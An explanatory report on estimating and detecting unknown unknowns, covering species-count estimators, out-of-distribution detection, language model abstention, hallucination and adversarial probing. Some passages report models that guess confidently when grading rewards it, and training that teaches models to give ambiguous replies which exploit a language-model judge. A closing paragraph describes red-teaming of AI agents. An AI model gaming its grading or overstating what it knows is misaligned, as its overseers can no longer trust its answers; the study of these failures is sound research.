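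The second rule depends on the players being alike. Grant and Quiggin accept that one player may be better at a problem than another, so a specialist who sees gaps in a trainee's knowledge has less reason to infer that she has similar ones. They also acknowledge that induction is never conclusive, can support conflicting claims, and could leave someone who took every possible surprise seriously unable to act. They therefore add a *small-world principle*, which allows a player to assume that she is aware of everything relevant if the rest of the game is simple enough. For example, a doctor whose past surprises all concerned long courses of treatment might reasonably ignore unforeseen possibilities when deciding whether to repeat a blood test. Someone still has to decide what counts as simple enough, and Grant and Quiggin say that the principle cannot guarantee against surprises.

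### When the source changes

All these estimates assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. A hospital log of respiratory infections that ended in November 2019 could have had very few singletons, and so a very small estimated missing mass. That estimate might have been accurate for the year before, but it could not have accounted for COVID-19.

Good–Turing also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose every infection spreads through a household, so that each diagnosis appears in the log at least twice. There are then no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0 however many infections have yet to arrive. The clinic can reduce this error by counting each household as one case. If the patients come from 700 households, each with a single infection, and 30 infections appear in just one household, the estimated chance that the next household brings a new infection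 is 30/700, or about 4.3 per cent.

Eriksson extends this idea to cases that contain several kinds at once, such as a day's catch of butterflies, provided that the number of kinds in each case is limited. Without a limit, prediction can be hopeless. In his example, all the animals live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either none of them or all of them. An expedition that finds none cannot tell whether the cave holds ten species or ten thousand.

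Dependence can also make the estimate too high. When Chung and colleagues asked workers for the economic output of each US state, one worker supplied almost all the early answers. A worker names each state only once, so the early data were mostly singletons, and most of the methods greatly overestimated what was missing. The estimates recovered after about 60 answers, but only someone who already knew there are 50 states could have known the early ones were wrong.

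### When nobody recognises a new kind

The estimate also depends on someone recognizing that a new kind is new. Suppose the clinic logs the program's diagnoses instead of the confirmed ones. Patients with unlisted diseases are then logged under listed ones. After 2,000 patients, every disease on the list may have appeared several times, giving an estimated missing mass of 0. The diagnoses in the log need to come from a source that can identify unlisted diseases, such as a laboratory or a specialist, and even these will miss some. If doctors record cases of psittacosis as influenza, those cases only raise the influenza count.

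The opposite error, counting one disease as several, inflates the estimate. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 30 singletons are alternative names or misspellings of common diseases. Correcting them reduces the estimated missing mass from 1.5 to 1 per cent and Chao's lower bound from 45 to 20. Chung and colleagues cleaned their data by hand before making any estimate.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* extends Good–Turing to data without named kinds by using a distance between cases. The clinic would count the patients whose records are further than a chosen distance from everyone else's. This doesn't require a diagnosis, but the distance can only reflect what the records contain. If the records leave out contact with birds, psittacosis may still be mistaken for influenza.

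### How much harm an unseen kind can do

Suppose the clinic is missing 45 diseases that each affect one patient in 3,000, which is consistent with both the missing mass of 1.5 per cent and Chao's bound. Of the next 10,000 patients, about 150 will have one of them. If all 45 are mild rashes, the harm is perhaps 150 uncomfortable weeks. If one is a deadly infection that spreads easily, about three of the 10,000 patients will arrive with it, and hundreds of people may die. The log of the first 2,000 patients would probably look the same in both cases, because it records only how often each disease appeared, and none of the 45 had appeared.

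Chung and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with 100 items of known value. When rare items could have high values, all their methods underestimated the total, even with many sources. Their corrections estimate the value of missing items from known ones, so a single missing item with an extreme value can make the estimate badly wrong. The rule of three has the same limitation. A ceiling of 0.15 per cent on the probability of a reaction may be acceptable for a headache, but for a fatal reaction it still allows for 15 deaths among the next 10,000 patients.

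## Testing whether a learned model recognises what it has not learned

From the clinic's log, we can estimate that about 1.5 per cent of its future patients will have a disease that is new to it, but not which patients they are. To identify them, the program needs a signal that it can compute for each patient on arrival. Suppose that the program is now a neural network that learned its 40 diseases from past patients' records. The network's own confidence, the obvious signal, often fails for patients with a new disease.

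### Why an unfamiliar patient gets a confident diagnosis

A neural network classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pᵢ = e<sup>zᵢ</sup> / (e<sup>z₁</sup> + e<sup>z₂</sup> + … + e<sup>z₄₀</sup>)

As before, the 40 results leave no probability for an unlisted disease. Suppose the score for influenza is twice the level of a blood marker, and every other disease scores 0.

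| Marker level | Score for influenza | Probability of influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.987 |

The influenza patients in the training records had levels of about 2. A patient with an unlisted disease has a level of 4, higher than anyone in the records, and the program diagnoses influenza with higher confidence than it did for any actual influenza case. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that this happens generally in a common type of neural network. As almost any input is scaled up without limit, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1.

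Softmax also discards information that might have helped, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 8 for influenza and 0 for the rest gives the same 0.987 as a score of −92 for influenza and −100 for the rest. A patient who fits influenza well can therefore get the same output as one who fits every disease badly.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave *open-set recognition* its standard formulation. An ordinary linear classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, so each class includes regions arbitrarily far from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues called the danger of labelling such regions *open space risk*, and proposed a classifier that assigns an input to a class only if it lies between two parallel planes, and otherwise rejects it.

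OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, brought the idea to deep networks. It works in three steps:

1. For each class, it averages the network's scores over the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. It measures how far a new input's scores are from that average, and uses the most distant training examples to judge how unusual the distance is.
3. It reduces the leading classes' scores accordingly, gives what it removed to an extra class called "unknown", and applies softmax to the enlarged list.

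If the patient with the marker level of 4 is unusual enough for OpenMax to remove 90 per cent of her influenza score, that score falls to 0.8 and the 7.2 removed goes to "unknown". The probabilities become 0.002 for influenza and 0.97 for "unknown". OpenMax has in effect given the catch-all hypothesis a probability by using distance in place of the missing likelihood. This probability is only as reliable as the distance measure, which cannot distinguish a new virus from influenza if both produce the same scores.

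### When detection cannot be learned

Later work mostly treats the problem as detecting *out-of-distribution inputs*, which come from a different source than the training data. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a model's highest softmax probability is a usable baseline for this. That probability is lower on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a threshold partly separates the two groups, although many unfamiliar inputs still score high.

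In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues asked when a method that trains only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. Suppose that 1 in 100 influenza patients has a certain combination of test results. It may be that no unlisted disease produces this combination, or that most of them do. The training records would be the same in both cases, so the program would learn the same rule. That rule must either accept or flag patients with this combination, so it will do badly in one of the two cases.

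Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap like this, and that even without overlap it is unlearnable for many types of classifier. They also show that it can be learned under some conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the classifier can represent every way of sorting them. Such a classifier can eventually be trained on nearly all the familiar cases and flag everything else. But a file with 300 yes-or-no results has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible versions, so this guarantee is of little use to the clinic.

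In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that the common detectors do not measure whether an input falls outside the classes a model has learned. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals, even though the aeroplane looks like neither. Methods based on uncertainty measure how hard the classes are to tell apart. They would flag the child with measles at 0.55 and scarlet fever at 0.30, both listed diseases, and pass an unlisted disease that has one symptom typical of influenza. Methods based on distance measure how far an input is from the training data, using features the classifier learned for another purpose. According to Li and colleagues, larger models, more data and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch.

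One might instead model the inputs themselves and flag improbable ones. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that this can fail badly too. Models trained to estimate the probability of small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to the animals and vehicles.

Developers in 2026 therefore have many detectors available, but none is guaranteed to work on inputs unlike those it was tested on. Some work well on changes that affect their features. When Manchingal rotated a handwritten 3, the belief-function network's uncertainty stayed low up to about 30 degrees in either direction and rose beyond that. Such results are hard to compare because methods measure uncertainty differently, so Manchingal proposes a common metric.

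Even a good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of patients with unlisted diseases and 5 per cent of everyone else. If 150 of the clinic's next 10,000 patients have an unlisted disease, it flags 135 of them, along with about 490 others, so nearly four in five flags are wrong. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at the file, but probably not if it leads to a biopsy.

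### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model produces text, so it can reply "I don't know" without anyone adding a class for it. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such models can usefully estimate their own correctness. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "true". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The larger models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The predictions about whether they knew the answer partly generalised to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated there.

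Later stages of training can distort these probabilities. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four open models through the stages after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. After training on people's preferences between answers, the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the distortion, so the models had kept the information about which answers were doubtful.

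AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets of questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or have a similar defect. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning, which had improved results in mathematics and science, made abstention 24 per cent worse on average. The figures describe the models of 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, but they show that abstention need not improve along with other abilities.

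Nobody can properly answer most questions of this kind as they stand. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that a question with a verifiable answer that the model does not know is a different problem. A model can learn to spot a false premise from the wording, but the wording of "What is this person's birthday?" is the same whether or not the model has learned the date.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models invent such dates. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The researchers define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They make one argument about pretraining and another about how people grade the finished model.

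The pretraining argument compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Let p(x) be the frequency of statement x in the training text, which is assumed to contain no errors, and q(x) the probability that the model produces x. We can use the model as a classifier that accepts x if q(x) is above 1/|E|. Half of the test items are statements from the training source, and half are errors picked at random from E. Let A be the set of statements the classifier accepts and m the share of test items it misclassifies.

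1. The classifier wrongly rejects a share 1 − p(A) of the valid half and wrongly accepts a share |E ∩ A|/|E| of the other half. So 2m = 1 − p(A) + |E ∩ A|/|E|.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. So |E ∩ A|/|E| is at most q(E ∩ A), the probability that the model produces an accepted error.
3. Let δ be the difference between q(A) and p(A), ignoring its sign. Then 1 − p(A) is at most 1 − q(A) + δ. Here 1 − q(A) is the probability that the model produces a rejected statement, either an error or one of the valid statements, which together have probability at most |V|/|E|.
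4. Adding these up gives q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The model's error rate is therefore at least about twice the classifier's if the last two terms are small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues show that standard pretraining pushes it towards 0. If a date never appeared in the training text, no classifier can tell it from the wrong ones. For such dates, m is therefore close to its maximum of 1/2, and nearly all the model's statements about them are false.

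How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text left out. Good–Turing reasoning estimates this from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The preprint's exact bound subtracts from this share 2/364, δ and an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. In this example, with δ at 0, the minimum error rate is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

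The bound does not limit a model that always replies "I don't know", because that reply is far more common in the model's output than in the training text, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound therefore applies to models that imitate how often people state facts, and further training can in principle reduce this imitation.

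In the framework behind *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents can produce, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating if it states something true that Wikipedia does not contain. The later papers instead divide statements into valid ones and errors, but they still assume that somebody has already decided which statements are valid.

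### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that picking at random on a test with four options per question earns an average of 0.25 points per question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 preprint used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for an answer with small errors.

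The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers *and* state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of 3, an answer earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. In general, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile above L/(1 + L). (The preprint gives 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.)

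OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests, shows how much the penalty matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | GPT-5-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
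|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Plain accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. With any of the penalties, both score lower than a model that never answers. This alone doesn't show that they judge their own knowledge badly, since nobody had told them about a penalty.

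The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57 per cent on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, then a record, and a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent. That rate is a share only of the questions the model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all the questions and declined about 6 per cent.

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the diagnostic program does not name measles at a probability of 0.55, because the expected score is −0.8. But for the airport malaria patient, it calculates an expected score of 0.92 for "influenza", gives that answer and loses 3 points. The penalty discourages answers to which the program assigns a low probability, but it can't prevent a wrong answer to which the program assigns a high one.

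### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The *Nature* article tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a precaution: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the grading rule was stated, the precaution improved the score at every penalty. This supports their claim about incentives, at least for this precaution, but does not show how much of the guessing in existing models comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*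 (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment.

Moon tested willingness to abstain separately from use of a confidence threshold, in 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn, which, like a penalty for wrong answers, sets the confidence level below which a model should abstain. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", this rose to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent, which should have increased abstention, reduced it by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same change reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

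In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), so misjudging their own knowledge was not their only problem. This result may not carry over to the leading models, which are much larger and did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* study. Still, it means that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model knows its limits.

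Code outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon had ordinary code release an answer only if the model's probability that it was true, after recalibration, exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 per cent, the code released answers to 46, 17 and 4 per cent of the questions, and 71, 82 and 89 per cent of those answers were correct. The recalibration used correct answers from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the method did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than never answering. The models still produced a probability for every answer, but it did not indicate that the questions came from a different set.

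Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too often or teach it to exploit the grading. Moon trained a model to follow the threshold, and with the threshold set at 75 per cent it answered only 1 per cent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93 per cent. *KARL* (2026) reports that if another language model alone decides whether a reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, training produces ambiguous replies. The judge can count these as correct if they contain the answer and as abstentions if they don't.

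### Is hallucination inevitable?

In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues offered a proof, similar to Putnam's argument, that hallucination is inevitable. For any language model, one can define a world whose correct answers always differ from the model's. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees with the conclusion but rejects this argument, because in practice inputs and outputs have a limited length and there are only finitely many of them. The proof also counts "I don't know" as an error, and its imaginary world is like a test in which the tester changes the answer to 1 + 1 after every reply.

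Bowen Xu distinguishes two sources of hallucination. A model may misremember something in its training data, which further training can correct, or it may generalise wrongly to a case the data did not cover. Xu concludes that errors of generalisation are inevitable in the paper's "open world", where tasks are unlimited and the future need not resemble the past, because no finite experience can guarantee a correct generalisation.

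OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 preprint, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Xu replies that a system would be useless if it abstained whenever the answer was not in memory. In Xu's example, a system has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, and we expect it to work out 1 × 2. This is a poor example, because the answer follows logically from the two stored statements without any risky generalisation, and a database with a calculator could also give it. Diagnosis is a better example, because no stored rule guarantees that the next patient with symptoms of measles has the disease, and a program that abstained whenever its records did not settle the answer would never diagnose anyone.

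The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. A system can avoid all false answers by giving only those it can derive from reliable information. If it does more, it has to accept some errors, though Xu's argument does not show how many. Without a guarantee that each answer is right, errors are also only probable, though very probable for a system that answers millions of questions.

Xu argues that a second model trained to detect the first one's hallucinations also has to generalise from a limited set of examples, so it will misjudge some new cases. Fang's theorem supports this for classifiers. A detector may still halve the number of errors, which would be well worth having, but an answer it does not flag could be wrong.

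### Certificates of ignorance

A bare "I don't know" does not indicate what is missing. *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that a model instead fill in a form with four entries: the gap between fields that the question falls into, the concepts needed to answer it, a search query that might find them, and a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the model is of its ignorance. The form turns what this report calls a general gap into a specific one.

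Sahoo used Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to create 7,347 questions. The model received pairs of questions from seven fields, such as physics and law, and had to combine each pair into one question that required both. One was how mechanics and the Outer Space Treaty together determine who is at fault when satellites collide. Sahoo then trained the same model to write certificates, using a reward that weighted the overlap between its search query and a reference list of concepts at 0.5, naming at least three concepts at 0.3, and filling in the form correctly at 0.2.

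On 735 new questions, 99.5 per cent of the certificates had a valid format, and the average score for specificity was 0.967 out of 1. The specificity score only counts concepts, relevant or not, and reaches its maximum at four. A certificate with three irrelevant concepts and a useless query would have received half the full reward in training. The score for whether the query contained the right terms averaged 0.178. On 100 questions, a similar measure rose from 0.0421 before training to 0.0436 after. Sahoo reports this as a 3.6 per cent improvement, but only 27 of the 100 certificates improved.

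A separate classifier sorted questions into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns by how much the model's answers varied when each question was reworded. It was right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and correctly identified only 19 per cent of the known knowns.

These questions are not unknown unknowns in any of the senses distinguished in the background section. Qwen wrote them and listed the concepts each one required, so it did not lack the concepts. Nobody checked whether it could answer them. A question about satellites and treaties may be hard, but books and articles discuss such topics. The instructions for writing a certificate also stated that the question exceeded the model's knowledge, so the model never had to detect this itself. Every test question called for a certificate, so the test would not have penalised a model that also wrote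 certificates for questions it could easily answer.

Despite the title, the reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence in its ignorance, and Sahoo reports no test of whether that number is accurate. The form might still help a system that has detected a gap by some other means, because a doctor can use a search query more readily than an apology. A fair test would mix questions the model can answer with ones it can't, and require it to tell them apart.

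### What a good score shows

Whoever writes a test question about a gap must already know the gap exists. The test therefore covers what Luft and Ingham call the blind area of their grid, where others can see what the subject cannot. In *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) make the related point that uncertainty estimates rest on the assumption that a system's variables already include everything relevant.

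Developers can simulate a missing disease by withholding a known one from training. Suppose they train the program on 30 of its 40 diseases, test it on 30 patients with each of the other ten, and find that it flags all 300. By the rule of three, it probably misses at most 1 per cent of patients with those ten diseases. But ten is a very small sample of diseases. If the program missed 26 per cent of all unlisted diseases, ten chosen at random would include none of these about 5 per cent of the time. The developers also did not choose the ten at random, since they could withhold only diseases they knew.

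Testers do not have to know a gap in advance if they wait for new cases, although someone still has to recognise the gap later. If a clinic stores a diagnostic program's output for each new patient before the confirmed diagnosis arrives, some patients will turn out to have diseases that nobody had thought of testing. Language models can be tested in a similar way with questions about events after the end of their training data.

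## Searching for gaps by adversarial probing

A clinic that compares its program's output with later diagnoses will learn about airport malaria only after a patient has had the wrong treatment. It may also wait a long time, because if 1 patient in 100,000 has malaria without having travelled, there is only a 2 per cent chance that a log of 2,000 patients includes such a case. The developers can instead use *adversarial boundary probing*, a deliberate search for cases where the system is confident and wrong, near and beyond the edge of the range it claims to cover.

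### Why the search has to come from outside

The program's output is a poor guide to where to look for gaps. It gives influenza 0.98 for the airport patient, so if its diagnoses were ranked from least to most certain, hers would be near the bottom. Methods for choosing which cases people should check usually start from such a ranking. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, object that these methods find known unknowns and direct people away from confident errors. Everyday practice can have the same bias. In an example from Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), a person checks a photo's label only if the model is unsure of it.

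Checking cases at random avoids the bias, but it takes a lot of work when the important errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues describe a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains any. If a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of hateful pages and 95 per cent of harmless ones, people would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it had labelled harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

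A search therefore needs cases unlike those the model learned from, and correct answers that do not depend on the model. A computer can help produce the cases, but the correct answers must come from another source.

### The procedure

For the diagnostic program, the search could go as follows.

1. *State the claimed range of validity.* The developers write down which patients the program is meant for, such as "patients over 16 with a fever who have exactly one of the 40 listed diseases", and what it should do with anyone else. Without such a statement, they can dismiss any failure afterwards as outside the intended use.
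2. *Generate cases near and beyond the edge.* Testers take each condition in turn and look for patients who only just meet it or who fail it, such as a 15-year-old, someone with two listed infections at once, or someone with an unlisted disease. They also look for conditions that nobody wrote down, by asking what the patients in the training records had in common. This is how they might notice that every malaria patient had been to the tropics.
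3. *Keep the cases where the program is confident.* They run the program and set aside any case in which its leading diagnosis has a probability below, say, 0.9. The program already marks those cases as doubtful.
4. *Check the rest by an independent method.* This could be a laboratory test, or a specialist who has not seen the program's output. A second program trained on the same records would not do, because it would probably share the assumption about travel. If the patient is outside the stated range, it is enough to establish that, since the program should have declined to diagnose her.
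5. *Group the failures into kinds.* Twenty malaria patients who never travelled make 20 failures but only one kind, because a single false assumption explains them all. The groups show the developers what to repair.
6. *Decide when to stop.* This depends on how often new kinds of failure are still turning up and on how much harm an undiscovered one could do.

Testers can easily invent patients, but they must also decide each patient's diagnosis. If their medical knowledge is mistaken, they judge the program against a wrong answer. Records from other hospitals with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses are a better source of test cases, where they exist.

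### Paying people for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues made the search a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk submitted addresses of web pages that they thought a classifier would get wrong. The workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error they found. Other people the researchers trusted judged what the pages contained.

The researchers revised the game several times. At first, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had beaten the classifier. The researchers then showed them its verdict immediately, but this led workers to submit mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are easy to find. Some also sent in random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. So the researchers set one task for finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged and another for finding harmful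 pages that it missed. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, and paid the full 50 cents only for errors where it was almost certain.

They tested the game on two classifiers and compared it with a standard check, which divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from the standard check | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
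|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages somewhat overstate the game's success. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page, so they could discard the pages it got right, and the figures exclude those. The difference in the kind of error is more convincing. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with 100 per cent confidence. The standard check drew pages from every band but mostly found errors where the classifier was unsure.

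Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers had found only oddities. New models trained on the workers' pages could sort other pages from the same collection fairly accurately, so the failures followed patterns. These models did poorly on pages from the standard check, and vice versa, which showed that the game had uncovered weaknesses in areas that the standard check hardly touched.

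### Letting an algorithm choose where to look

The workers had to decide where to search. Lakkaraju and colleagues automated that decision. Their method needs unlabeled cases and the model's output for each, but no access to the model's workings or training data. It keeps the cases that the model assigned to one important class with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments). It then groups cases with similar features and confidence, and gives each group a short description.

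A *bandit algorithm* chooses the group from which the outside oracle labels the next case. Such algorithms, named after slot machines, divide a limited number of tries between options whose payoffs are unknown. At each step, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of cases checked in all groups and n is the number checked in this one. The second term favours groups that the search has neglected.

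Suppose a specialist has checked 30 patients whom the program confidently diagnosed with influenza. She found 4 errors among 20 patients with a cough, and 1 error among 10 who live near the airport. If each error counts as 1 and checks carry no penalty, the first group scores 0.20 + 0.58 = 0.78 and the second 0.10 + 0.82 = 0.92. The next case therefore comes from the airport group, despite its lower error rate so far. Lakkaraju and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each label. Since every check removes a case from its group, they give a group's older results less weight as the group shrinks.

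They tested the method on film reviews, product reviews and pictures, with a budget for the oracle to label 20 per cent of the confident cases. For the pictures, they trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The algorithm then searched often among white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and seldom among white cats, which were included. It came closer to the best possible search than choosing cases at random, choosing the least certain cases or choosing those least like the training data. On product reviews, where the classifier was trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, an existing bandit algorithm using the same groups did slightly better.

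The method relies on errors clustering. The researchers created most of the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data, which made clustering likely. Real gaps may be more scattered. The algorithm also searches only the collection it receives. If nobody in that collection lives near an airport, a larger budget will not reveal the problem with malaria.

People can supply what the collection lacks. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a method that learns readable rules approximating the model's confident predictions, then challenges workers to find cases that contradict them. A rule for the diagnostic program might be "fever and no travel to the tropics means no malaria". A doctor who had treated a case of airport malaria would know the rule was wrong.

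### Bugs as species

*Fuzzing* means running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signs of error. Testers don't have to think of a particular bug beforehand, because a crash is visible whatever caused it. Similarly, when a patient treated for influenza keeps getting worse, her doctor can see that the diagnosis may be wrong without ever having heard of the disease she has. The search depends less on what the testers can imagine when the sign of failure is more general.

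Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as species discovery. Each input is a sampled organism, and a species can be a bug or any other program behaviour that the tester chooses to count. One input may belong to several species. The Good–Turing estimator then gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared so far, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new species.

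For example, if a million inputs have caused no error and 50 species have appeared exactly once, the bound is about 50 in a million. Because testers can name "a crash" in advance, they can also use the rule of three, which gives a tighter limit of 3 in a million. The species count is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it shows whether the inputs are still reaching new behaviour.

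### Two estimates for deciding when to stop

A team probing the diagnostic program can use the same count. If 1,000 probes find 12 kinds of failure exactly once, the next probe has a chance of about 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent, of finding a new kind. The team can expect to find one new kind for roughly every 83 probes. If each probe costs $20 in specialists' time, finding the next kind will cost about $1,700, which the clinic can compare with the harm that such a failure might do. Because testers choose unusual patients on purpose, the 1.2 per cent applies only to probes and is a poor guide to how often the clinic will meet a new kind of failure.

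Good–Turing's assumption that cases are independent is doubtful here, because good testers choose each probe based on what they have already found. Suppose that, after 1,000 probes, the team uses 12 more to reproduce, once each, the 12 kinds of failure it has seen only once. Every kind has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate falls from 1.2 per cent to 0, although the team has learned nothing about the failures it has not found. If the testers instead avoid every kind they have already seen, every kind appears only once and the estimate is likely to be too high.

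Many fuzzers are adaptive too. They keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and generate variations of them. According to *STADS*, this can cause sudden surges of new species. A fuzzer may spend hours producing files that a program rejects at the first check, with little new behaviour. Once one file passes, its variations can reach all the code behind that check. An estimate made just before then would have been far too low. A team can guard against this by also running a separate set of probes, drawn at random by a rule fixed in advance, and counting singletons only in that set.

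Another estimate, *capture–recapture*, uses two teams that search independently. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 faults, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of *all* the faults, its 24 faults imply a total of 24/0.4 = 60. The general formula is

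total ≈ (faults found by the first team × faults found by the second team) / faults found by both

The two teams together found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so about 18 remain. Chance alone gives the total a typical error of about 8. The result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Faults found by both teams | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 51 | 189 |
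| 12 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 18 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

Suppose that the program has 100 faults, of which a hospital doctor would think of 40. Both teams consist of hospital doctors. One finds 30 of the 40 and the other finds 24, and by chance they share about 18. The estimated total is 40, which is right for the faults that hospital doctors think of but leaves out the other 60. The teams have found 36 faults between them, so the search seems nearly over when 64 remain. If the teams instead divide the work, so that one tests children and the other adults, they will find few faults in common and the estimated total will be much too large.

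### Probing AI agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, apply this sort of search to AI agents, which are language models that can act over many steps. They set up six agents with email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The team chose this method, known as *red-teaming*, to find unknown unknowns before such agents are used on a large scale. They argue that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas it takes a great deal of evidence to show that it is robust.

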